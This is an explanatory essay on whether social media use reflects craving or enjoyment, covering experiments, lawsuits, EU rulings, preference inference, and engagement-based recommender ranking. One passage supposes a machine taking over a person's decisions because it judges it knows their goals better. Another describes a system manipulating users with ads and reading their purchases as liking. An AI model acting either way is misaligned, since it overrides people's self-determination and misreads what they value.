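Suppose the best other use of someone's time is worth 5 to them, and the effort of tapping a button subtracts 1. If they have to tap to start the next video, they will watch it only if it is worth more than 6 to them. If it starts automatically and they have to tap to leave, they will watch anything worth more than 4. Autoplay therefore adds videos worth between 4 and 6, without making any video more attractive or enjoyable. Some of these, the ones worth less than 5, are worth less to them than the other use of their time. A real tap takes very little effort, so removing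 the moment of decision may matter more than saving the effort.

A notification is a cue that can reach people when they aren't using the app. The sound or badge signals a possible message or like, much as a lever signals food to a rat, and might trigger "wanting" in someone who was happily doing something else. But people may also have an ordinary reason to look, because a friend has written.

Someone who checks a recent post may find 20 new likes or none. Unpredictable food rewards can make a lever more attractive to rats, so unpredictable likes might make an app's icon more attractive to people. Romero Saletti and Van den Broucke (2024), in *Focusing the Attention on What Truly Matters*, argue that Instagram uses design elements from behavioral psychology to create habit loops. Their claim is plausible, but a good test would turn one feature on for some users and off for others, and measure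 both how much they enjoy the app and how long they use it.

### How far the slot machine comparison goes

Scrolling resembles playing a slot machine in that each swipe takes a moment, the next post may be dull or delightful, and the feed has no obvious end. In *Digital addiction*, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that social media, like gambling apps, is always available and that companies continually refine it by testing different versions on different groups of users (A/B testing).

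Checking for likes is less like playing a slot machine. A gambler who spins more often gets more payouts, but likes accumulate whether or not the user checks. Unlike near misses, likes can also teach people something, since getting few likes on one photograph may help someone choose a better one next time.

Unlike slot players, who lose money on average, social media users mainly give up time, and they may get a useful recipe or news of a friend in return. Leaving social media can also mean missing what friends are planning, which isn't usually a risk of leaving a slot machine.

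### Do people post for likes?

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) treats posting on social media like a rat pressing a lever for a reward. It uses the same principle as Niv's model of how fast animals work, in which animals lose more reward by waiting when the rate of reward is higher. If likes are rewards, people should post again sooner when they have been getting more likes.

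The study covered over a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of them on Instagram and the rest on forums about gardening or fashion. When people had been getting likes at a high rate, the gap between their posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter on Instagram and 8 to 18% shorter on the forums. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the learning model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which likes had no effect.

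These data can't rule out other explanations, such as that someone on vacation may post more often and also take pictures that people like more. Lindström's group therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that appeared to come from other participants. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they got fewer likes.

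The experiment is good evidence that likes can make people post sooner, but the effect was modest. On average, posts in the high condition got more than three times as many likes, yet this changed people's pace by only about a tenth. The result also doesn't show whether wanting or liking was responsible, because someone who enjoys likes would also post sooner to get more of them. Lindström and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more satisfied with posts that got more likes. They acknowledge that their data don't show whether heavy use is addictive or how the brain produces it. They also studied only posting, while infinite scroll and autoplay mainly affect reading and watching.

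### Using apps more than planned

Economists often define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something now increases demand for it later. Self-control problems mean that people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for both in an experiment first reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits that took effect the next day.

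The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After they ended, the group still used the apps 19 minutes less per day for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, although nobody paid people to set them. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limit-setting tool, which suggests that many expected to use the apps more than they wanted to and valued help in stopping.

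The researchers combined these results in a model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, so eliminating them would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day. The measured effect of the limits accounts for 22 of those minutes. The other 26 come from the model's account of habit formation, in which using the apps less today also reduces demand tomorrow. The estimate could be too low, since the researchers assumed that the limits had removed every self-control problem, and most of the other assumptions they tried produced larger estimates.

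The figure is also an average, and participants varied widely. For 22% of them, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day, while for 13% they added more than 100. The figure covers web browsers as well as social media, and it predates much of the growth of short videos.

"Wanting" could cause some of this unplanned use. A notification might trigger an urge to open the app that the person didn't feel when they made their plan. But someone might also enjoy every minute of late-night scrolling and give too little thought to how tired they will be tomorrow. They would exceed their plan even though they liked the app as much as they wanted it. We can't distinguish these cases from the experiment's results, because it didn't measure how much people enjoyed the extra minutes.

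Delays might help distinguish them. Some people in the limit group could override a limit immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others could not override it at all. If people keep scrolling because of a brief surge of desire, even a two-minute wait should help many of them stop. Allcott and colleagues are now analyzing this part of the experiment.

People can use an app too much and still benefit from it. The economists estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, but that a single platform gives them between $50 billion and over $300 billion in value. The value estimates depend heavily on how much money people would demand to give up a platform, which may be a poor measure of benefit.

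### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to leave the platform for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The median answer, adjusted to represent American users, was $100. They then randomly chose some of the users who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate their accounts.

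People who left reported slightly better well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, which is about enough to move someone from the 50th to the 54th percentile. About 80% agreed that the break had been good for them. Yet they still wanted a substantial payment to stay away for another four weeks, and the break lowered the amount they asked for by at most 14%.

This looks like wanting something more than liking it, but the price may reflect other benefits. For example, people who left Facebook knew less about the news, and someone may reasonably value being informed even if the news makes them unhappy. The price people ask also reflects cognitive wanting more than wanting triggered by a cue, because they have time to think about what they would miss.

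Some people may stay on social media mainly because everyone else does. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) describes a study in which many young people would demand a significant amount of money to quit Instagram and TikTok, but would also pay to remove the apps from their whole community. These answers are consistent if the young people dislike the apps but would dislike being left out even more. In that case, a company that counted their hours on an app would mistake their wish to avoid being left out for a benefit of the app.

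Later experiments found smaller effects on well-being. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. They paid some people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the others to do so for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

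People who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it on them. The experiment therefore compares these platforms with whatever people used instead, and can't show what would happen if people spent less time on their phones. If the replacement apps have similar feeds, the small effects may be weak evidence about feeds in general.

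Smaller trials have had conflicting results. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a meta-analysis of randomized trials, reports that cutting down reduced depression symptoms. But *Causal effects of social media use* reports that cutting down did not significantly improve emotional well-being, self-esteem or sleep in young adults who used social media heavily.

Trials like these may also miss harms to whole groups. Felton (2026) points out that they usually ask one person to quit while that person's friends stay online. If social media has replaced most of a group's time together, someone who quits alone will still have few people to meet. Testing this would require whole schools or groups of friends to quit at once.

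Most of this experimental evidence also comes from adults. Another chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) argues that social media is not safe for adolescents, because ordinary use exposes them to direct harms and a greater risk of depression and anxiety. The small average effects in adults can't refute this, because teenagers may respond differently and an average can hide serious harm to a minority.

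### Is heavy use an addiction?

The main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses recognizes gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Estimates of how many people are addicted depend greatly on how researchers ask. In the 2020 experiment on digital addiction, 41% of participants said they often or always had at least one of the more severe signs of phone addiction, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down. A clinical diagnosis typically requires several symptoms, so a single sign is much weaker evidence of addiction than a diagnosis.

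Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram. Nautilus reports that 18% felt at least somewhat addicted, while other coverage says only about 2% had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. A second part of the research brought the total to 1,204 people. According to Nature Asia (2025), this part linked seeing one's use as an addiction with blaming oneself and the platform more. Anderson and Wood suggest that news coverage leads people to overestimate how addicted they are, and that calling their use an addiction may make it harder to regain control.

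This is a good reason not to treat people who call themselves addicted as if they had been diagnosed. But the 2% figure depends on the questionnaire and its cutoff, and people who score below the cutoff can still have trouble controlling their use. On a large platform, 2% of users can be millions of people.

Anderson and Wood think that most excessive use is habit. Psychologists define a habit as a response that a familiar situation triggers with little thought. This is narrower than the economists' idea that past use increases later demand. Over 70% of the participants in the 2020 experiment often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up. That could be a habit, a response to "wanting", or a sensible way to read messages. Moving the app's icon would be a simple way to test whether someone is acting from habit or "wanting". A person acting from habit might tap the old spot and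 then lose interest, while a person who felt a strong pull would look for the app.

The evidence that apps sensitize the dopamine system is thin. Lindström and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which likes engage much the same systems as food or money. But we would expect this of any reward, including one that people enjoy and use in moderation. Better evidence would be a study that followed people as they began to use an app heavily and found that their dopamine response to its cues grew more than their enjoyment did.

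The payment experiment also gives no clear sign of sensitization, which should keep people strongly drawn to the apps even after they cut down. On average, participants kept using the apps less for at least six weeks after the payments ended, but a minority could still have felt as drawn to them as ever.

### Courts and regulators

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who says she became addicted to them as a child. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta had appealed by July 10 (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). In August, Meta reached a settlement with US states that is worth up to $18 billion and limits teenagers' use of its platforms.

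A second Los Angeles case, in which teenagers sued Meta and Snap, ended without a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reported Meta's settlement on October 30. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap's settlements with two plaintiffs became public on November 2 and ended the trial during jury selection.

The March verdict concerns the companies' conduct and the harm to one person. The jury did not have to decide how many users are addicted, or whether people want the apps more than they like them. The settlements are even weaker evidence, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. But the small average effects in experiments don't show that the jury was wrong, because the apps may have affected this plaintiff much more than most people.

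In February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission thinks infinite scroll can put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok, which calls the findings false, could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover.

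In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook (NL Times, *Addictive design*, 2026). It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll (Stanciuc, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, 2026). On November 6, Euronews reported that the EU had also told TikTok to change its main feed (*EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

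Regulators need a way to tell an addictive feature from one that people simply enjoy, since both increase use. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether users would choose the feature in advance. Someone might turn autoplay off every morning if the app offered the choice, and still watch for an hour when it is on. If platforms have to remove autoplay or infinite scroll in Europe, researchers could also compare users before and after the change to see whether they miss the feature or are glad it is gone.

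## What can be inferred about a person's values from what they pursue?

Like regulators, anyone who infers people's values from their behavior must work out whether people enjoy what they pursue or are only drawn to it. Economists usually rely on revealed preference, the principle that if someone chooses A when they could have had B, they prefer A. Concluding that A is also better for them requires assuming that whatever moves people toward an option is also what makes it good for them. If "wanting" can drive behavior without liking, this assumption is sometimes false.

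### Liking plus pull

Suppose each option has a liking value, L, and an extra pull, W, which covers anything else that moves the person toward it. The person tends to choose the option with the higher total, but not always:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−[(L_A + W_A) − (L_B + W_B)]))

When the totals are equal, the person chooses A half the time. They choose A 73% of the time when its total is higher by 1, and 88% of the time when it is higher by 2.

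Let A be a slot machine with L = 1 and W = 3, and let B be a walk with L = 3 and W = 0. The totals are 4 and 3, so this person chooses the machine 73% of the time, although they like walking more. Someone else may have the same values for the walk but enjoy the machine, with L = 4 and W = 0, and they will also choose it 73% of the time. An observer could not tell these two people apart from their choices between the machine and the walk, however many choices they recorded.

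The machine gives the first person 2 fewer units of pleasure than the walk, but an observer who assumes that W is zero will conclude that it gives both people 1 more. Over 100 choices, the first person loses about 146 units of pleasure compared with always walking. Measuring how hard the two people will work for each option doesn't help, because in effort discounting they weigh the work against the same total.

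The pull of a reward can also change from one minute to the next. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, describe Cindy Wyvell's experiment on Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, the extra lever pressing that a reward cue prompts. The reward was sugar and the cue was a sound. Some rats received amphetamine in the mesolimbic dopamine system, and when the sound played, they pressed more than four times as often as before and over 50% more than undrugged rats that heard it. The extra pressing stopped when the sound did. The drug did not increase pressing without the sound, nor did it increase liking reactions to sugar. An observer who took pressing as a measure of value would conclude that sugar became several times as valuable to the drugged rats whenever the sound played.

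### Inferring goals from behavior

In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and an AI system learns behavior that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with a person's behavior and searches for a reward that would explain it, so that a machine could help the person without anyone writing down what the person wants.

Many versions assume that people usually choose the best option and make random mistakes, as in the formula above without W. Random mistakes average out over many choices, but a persistent pull does not, because it shifts the person's choices in the same direction every time.

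Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program could predict this person's smoking accurately and still be wrong about what they value. The researchers therefore included two common sources of error in their model: false beliefs and inconsistency over time.

They represented inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. In one version, a reward's value is its amount divided by 1 plus the delay in days. $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On the 30th day, the values are again 100 and 55, and the person takes the $100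 instead.

The researchers applied this to a simulated neighborhood with a vegetarian cafe and two identical donut stores. Alice sets off toward the cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. If she had wanted donuts all along, she should have gone to the other store, which was closer. Under the model, her route makes sense if she preferred the cafe but did not foresee the temptation. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store, which suggests that she foresaw the temptation.

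In another test, someone chose the donut store twice and the cafe once, taking the longer route to the cafe. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the cafe, while a model that did not allow for inconsistency over time inferred that they preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 27 (54%) thought the person preferred the cafe, which is too close to an even split to show that people generally agree with the first model.

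The route alone was not enough for people to conclude that Alice had given in to temptation. Their explanations also depended on what they already knew. A group that had seen the person go to the cafe on two earlier trips rated temptation as the best explanation for a route like Alice's. A group without this background more often suggested that she didn't know about the closer store or liked the farther one better.

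This method can correct for a bias the researcher has already described. Hyperbolic discounting accounts for some effects of "wanting", such as the temptation of a nearby donut, but a cue can increase "wanting" without bringing the reward any closer. Evans and colleagues also judged their model by whether people agreed with it, and those people could make the same mistakes as the model. They list finding a better standard as a priority for future work.

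Imperfect choices can still reveal some preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that when people make yes-or-no decisions, it is easier to infer how they weigh the two possible kinds of mistake if the facts are less certain. Suppose a doctor thinks that missing a disease is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. The doctor should treat anyone whose chance of having the disease is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If every patient is almost certainly ill or almost certainly healthy, doctors with very different priorities will make the same decisions, so an observer needs to see decisions about patients closer to the 20% threshold to infer this doctor's priorities.

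The analysis also applies to some people who do not decide optimally. But a constant pull toward treating patients would lower the doctor's threshold just as a greater fear of missing the disease would, so the observer still has to rule out such a pull using other evidence.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this method does not separate people's goals from their irrationality. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which represents their goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behavior and contains all their biases. An observer who knows what the person would do in every situation has to infer both parts from that behavior.

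Any behavior can be explained by any goal if we assume a suitable planner, meaning the process that turns goals into actions. Someone who always orders the dish they enjoy most may like good food and choose well, or may hate good food and always choose the worst dish by their own standards. The second explanation reverses both the goal and the planner, which takes very little extra code. The two explanations are therefore about equally complex, as measured by the length of the shortest program that produces each.

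Other absurd explanations are at least as hard to rule out. The person may want nothing and just behave this way. Or their only goal at each moment may be to do exactly what they are doing, so they never make a mistake. A short program can build either explanation from a full description of the behavior. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce that behavior, so these two are always among the simplest.

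Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than these, but they do not prove it. Their main reason is that a realistic account of human bias needs a lot of detail. For example, when people have just thought about the last digits of their social security number, those digits affect how much they will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But even if the sensible explanation were just as simple as the others, the observer would have no way to choose between them.

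People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behavior. These include views about which goals are likely and what counts as acting reasonably, so Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions.

A useful assumption is that the slot machine's lights and sounds change its pull but not how much the person likes playing. If the person chooses the machine only 12% of the time when it is silent and unlit, its total must have fallen from 1 above the walk's to 2 below. Under that assumption, the lights and sounds would account for all 3 units of W. But if the person enjoys the lights and sounds, some of the drop is in L.

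Another approach is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand but faces a bet from Bob, who seems extremely confident. She matches the bet. She may want to win money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and expect to lose because he seems so confident. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to match the bet. If we could see how Alice made her decision, we could check whether she relied on her cards or on Bob's behavior.

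We would still have to know what each part of the procedure stood for. Research on liking has the same limitation. A rat's tongue protrusions help separate liking from "wanting" only if we accept that they reflect liking, and the parallels with human ratings are a good reason to accept this. What people say about their enjoyment is also behavior, so we can use it only if we assume that they are mostly honest and know how they feel. These assumptions seem reasonable, and without some of them we could not learn anyone's values.

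### Choices that cues turn into mistakes

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel make a more specific assumption. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, propose that cues can put people in a state in which the brain represents a decision incompletely. The cue does not change what they prefer, but it can lead them to choose something else. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, developed this idea into a model with three premises:

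1. When addicted people use a drug, it is often a mistake.
2. Past use makes them more sensitive to cues that trigger such mistakes.
3. They understand this and try to manage it.

According to the summary in *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015), a cue may put someone into a "hot" mode in which they take the drug whatever their preferences. An observer can then judge what is good for them by ignoring choices made in the hot mode and inferring their preferences from the rest. If someone smokes only when others are smoking, the observer would conclude that they prefer not to smoke.

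But perhaps they just enjoy smoking more in company. Similarly, someone may give to charity only when they see a photograph of a hungry child. The photograph may trigger a mistake, or it may make them notice something they care about but usually ignore. In both examples, a cue changes behavior, and the observer must already have a view about which state shows the person's real preferences. That view has to come from outside the model, which can only describe its consequences.

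Bernheim and Rangel can reply that they use evidence beyond the choices themselves, from psychology, neuroscience and clinical practice. Their third premise suggests that people's attempts to control their own future behavior are also evidence. A smoker who throws away their cigarettes and avoids bars is treating their own future smoking as a mistake, so the observer does not have to decide this for them. I think this is the best answer to the objection, but it is incomplete, because someone with an eating disorder may also plan carefully to avoid food, and few people would conclude that eating is their mistake.

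Later economists also use evidence other than choices. *A foundation for cue triggered behavior* presents a model that researchers can test by combining data on choices with other kinds of data.

Deciding that some of a person's choices are mistakes creates another risk. If a machine had an accurate model of someone's goals and that person chose badly, it could serve those goals better by taking over their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann point this out and say that their mathematics does not yet include any idea of self-determination. A person may reasonably care about making their own decisions even if a machine would make better ones.

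### Pleasure, desire and achievement

In the slot machine example, we have so far assumed that liking is what matters. Hedonists accept this, since they hold that only pleasure and the absence of suffering are good for a person in themselves. They can easily explain what goes wrong when a rat keeps returning to a shock rod: it gets pain and apparently no pleasure.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection to hedonism. The machine would give someone a lifetime of wonderful experiences, such as the experience of writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to enter it, which suggests that they care about actually writing the novel and not only about how it feels. They may also refuse because they distrust the machine or dislike giving up the life they know, so their refusal is only moderate evidence against hedonism.

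Other philosophers think that what is good for people is getting what they would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. This explains why getting a drug is bad for someone who wants it only because they wrongly expect to enjoy it. It works less well for someone who may know that a drug will harm them and give them no pleasure, and still crave it. Peter Railton's version of the theory avoids this problem by defining what is good for someone as what a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to want. A fully informed smoker would probably want their actual self not to crave cigarettes. But nobody can observe the fully informed smoker, so an observer has to guess what that person would want.

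Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) argues instead that to desire something is for the brain's reward-learning system to treat it as a reward. Desires usually cause action and pleasure, but neither is essential to them. A person could therefore feel strongly drawn to something they desire only weakly, or desire something without doing much to get it. This fits the evidence that motivation and pleasure can occur separately, but addictive drugs are harder for the theory to explain. They act on the dopamine system that the theory relies on, so Schroeder needs a way to distinguish a real reward from a drug that merely produces the signal for one. Even if he is right about what people desire, satisfying the desire may not be good for them.

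People also pursue things they value but do not much enjoy. A mountaineer may be cold and frightened for most of a climb, and someone caring for a dying parent may be miserable most days. They may carry on without expecting enough pleasure later to make up for it, because they think reaching the summit or looking after the parent is worthwhile in itself.

We can add this to the model by dividing W into two parts, the pull of cues and the value a person gives something apart from pleasure. Each of these people then chooses A over a B with a total of 3 exactly 73% of the time:

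| Person | Liking for A | Pull of cues | Other value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Feels drawn to A by cues | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Thinks A is worthwhile | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

An observer who could measure liking perfectly could tell the first person from the other two, but could not tell the gambler from the mountaineer, because both like A at 1 and choose it more often than their pleasure would justify. If the observer then helped everyone get what they liked most, the mountaineer would stay at home. Inferring values from liking instead of wanting would therefore correct the error about the gambler but introduce one about the mountaineer.

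This problem reached AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want or value, partly through essays on the forum LessWrong. The forum's *Wanting vs Liking* lists posts by Scott Alexander (2010 and 2011) and Luke Muehlhauser (2011). Alexander pointed out that economists' idea of utility is based on what people choose, not what they enjoy, and asked whether a machine built to help people should go by their choices or their enjoyment. Muehlhauser used the neuroscience to argue that people want more than pleasure, so an AI that only maximized pleasure would leave out much of what they want. His *The Neuroscience of Desire* advised readers to pay attention to all their desires, not just those for pleasure. Mateusz Bagiński's *wanting and liking* (2023) later reviewed the research for people working on AI safety.

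Muehlhauser is right that people do not act only for pleasure, but it does not follow that every desire deserves the same weight. Someone can crave a drug they no longer enjoy, and that craving is also a desire for something other than pleasure. The dopamine experiments show that such desires exist, but not which of them an AI should satisfy.

### Does a craving show what a person values?

If we count only cognitive wanting, meaning the goals that people can state and explain, as part of what they value, we exclude cravings but also some urges that people endorse. A parent's urge to pick up a crying baby is a response to a cue, as a craving is, but few parents would disown it. Stated goals are also not always a better guide to values, since someone may pursue a career mainly because they wrongly believe it will make them happy.

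Holton, a philosopher, and Berridge offer a better way to separate these cases, by looking at how a desire formed. They start with an animal that has to learn which foods are good for it. The animal could form beliefs about each food and work out what to eat. It could also skip the beliefs and let each good meal directly increase its desire for that food. All it needs is a running average, which it updates after every sample:

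new average = old average + (latest value − old average)/number of samples

Suppose an animal's first four strawberries had an average value of 5 and the fifth is worth 10. The new average is 5 + (10 − 5)/5 = 6, so the animal now wants strawberries slightly more. The formula corrects errors much as dopamine prediction errors do, but Holton and Berridge use it to explain how desires form rather than beliefs. In their account, dopamine carries the correction, and a separate signal, perhaps involving the transmitter glutamate, produces the momentary desire when a cue appears.

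A desire that forms in this way is good evidence of past benefit. An animal's desire for strawberries, for example, indicates that strawberries have been good for it, even if the animal does not know why it wants them.

An addictive drug can make the average inaccurate. Suppose the fifth sample is a drug worth 5, the same as the average so far, but it adds 20 to the correction by acting directly on dopamine. The average rises to 5 + 20/5 = 9, although the animal has gained nothing extra. This can happen again with the next dose, because the drug produces the signal even when it is no better than expected. Holton and Berridge conclude that addiction can produce an irrational desire, which arises when a normally rational system malfunctions.

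This argument depends on the craving's source, not its strength, which helps it meet an objection from Noggle (2016). Noggle argues that very strong motivation could explain why addiction seems compulsive only if the desires were irresistible, and people with addictions can often resist them. If so, a craving's strength is not enough reason to dismiss the choices it leads to. But a resistible craving can still come from a falsified record, which would make it poor evidence of benefit.

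Holton and Berridge do not extend this conclusion to gambling, shopping or the internet, because these activities do not act on dopamine directly. On their account, a strong desire to gamble must have begun with something that the person enjoyed or that benefited them in some other way. The desire can fade very slowly after the person stops liking the activity, so it may accurately reflect past enjoyment or benefit but not present. This account may not hold for slot machines. A machine that plays winning sounds after a loss may also produce a desire that misrepresents what the person enjoyed or gained, even though it delivers no drug.

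They offer another argument that relapse does not reflect an informed preference. People who have been through withdrawal know the harms of addiction better than anyone and have already endured the worst part of quitting. If drug use were an ordinary choice, they should be among the least likely to start again, yet they are much more likely to use the drug than people who never tried it. This comparison is weaker than it looks because people who especially enjoy a drug are more likely both to start using it and to return to it. A better comparison would be between people who enjoyed the drug equally at first.

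Self-control also makes behavior harder to interpret. Someone who does not drink at a party may have no desire to drink, or may be resisting a strong one. Holton and Berridge note that self-control takes effort and weakens with stress and fatigue. A person may therefore drink more during a stressful month without valuing alcohol more than before.

### When pursuit is good evidence

In the model, an observer who ranks two options by how often someone chooses them will get the order of liking wrong only if the less-liked option has more pull, and its lead in pull is larger than the other option's lead in liking. The slot machine leads the walk by 3 in pull and trails it by 2 in liking, so the ranking is wrong. If the walk had a pull of 2, the totals would be 4 for the slot machine and 5 for the walk, so the person would choose the walk more often and the ranking would be right.

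Choices between similar things are therefore better evidence of what a person likes. Two restaurants on the same street probably have about the same pull, so someone who keeps choosing one of them probably likes it more. A choice between a restaurant and a slot machine is weaker evidence, because one may have more pull than the other.

Pull can also grow with liking. Suppose each option's pull is half its liking. Someone who likes A at 4 and B at 3 then chooses A 82% of the time instead of 73%. The observer will overestimate how much more they like A, but will get the order right. Pull probably grows with liking in many cases, since "wanting" normally builds up from rewards that were good.

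The record also has to be accurate and recent. Pursuit is good evidence of a person's values when they have tried the options, still get what they used to get from them, and have not taken a drug that acts directly on dopamine. It is better evidence if they make the same choice when no cue is present, when they are calm, and when they plan ahead. They also need a real alternative. Someone may use an app every day only because all their friends do.

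A lack of pleasure is not a reason to dismiss someone's choice to climb a mountain or care for a parent. It matters more whether the person understands what the activity involves and still thinks it worthwhile, both before and after doing it.

Finally, the observer should not influence the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a machine-learning system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they really like it.

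## What happens when a recommender system learns from engagement?

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts or videos each person sees. It influences the choices it learns from, because people can only watch or reply to what it shows them. If they watch something because they feel drawn to it, and the system treats watching as a sign that they benefit, it will show them more of the same.

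### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, published its ranking code in August 2026, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) reported. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the code, the system builds a feed in four steps:

1. It gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers.
2. For each post, it makes about 60 predictions about this person, such as the chance that they will like, answer or report it, and how many seconds they will look at it.
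3. It multiplies each prediction by a weight that X has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the scores, for example to keep one author from filling the feed, then selects 50 posts and shows 35 of them.

Suppose the system is comparing a recipe with a political argument. With some of the published weights and invented predictions, the scores are:

| Prediction | Weight | Recipe | Argument |
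|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 5 | 1% | 6% |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of a report | −234 | 0% | 0.05% |
| Score | | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The argument ranks higher, although the viewer is more than twice as likely to like the recipe. A reply has ten times the weight of a like, partly because replies are rarer and would otherwise hardly affect the score. The weights apply to predictions about this viewer, so a report from someone else does not subtract 234 points from the post's score.

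The system uses what the person does next as data for later predictions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes this cycle on one of China's largest short-video platforms, where the system represents each user's tastes as a long list of numbers that it infers from past behavior and keeps updating. It gets little data on videos it rarely shows, so it can keep underestimating someone's interest in them. To address a similar problem, X's code occasionally moves a little-seen post from a small account up to about 15th place in the feed.

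More data makes predictions of engagement more accurate, but it doesn't distinguish what people like from what merely draws their attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* warned that ranking by passive signals, such as pausing on a post, amplifies content that people can't help looking at. X's current ranking formula includes predicted viewing time.

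### Longer sessions that leave people worse off

A platform could make this mistake even if it cared only about its users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, using a model of someone who views one item after another. The person makes decisions with an impulsive System 1, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective System 2, which thinks ahead. The researchers treat System 2's preferences as the person's real ones.

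The model has four variables:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the person could be doing instead. (In the previous section, W stood for pull.)
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which makes the person go on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", as in a snack that makes you want one more.

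A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested, which lasts for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gives a net benefit of v̄ − W per item. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for an average of p/(1 − p) more items. These items give system 2 nothing and each costs it W. The expected session length, T, and net benefit, S, are therefore:

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

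E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If E[S] would be negative, system 2 stays away from the platform, and both become zero.

Let v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so system 2 stays interested for five items on average. If the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else, the results are:

| p | Average items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
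| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

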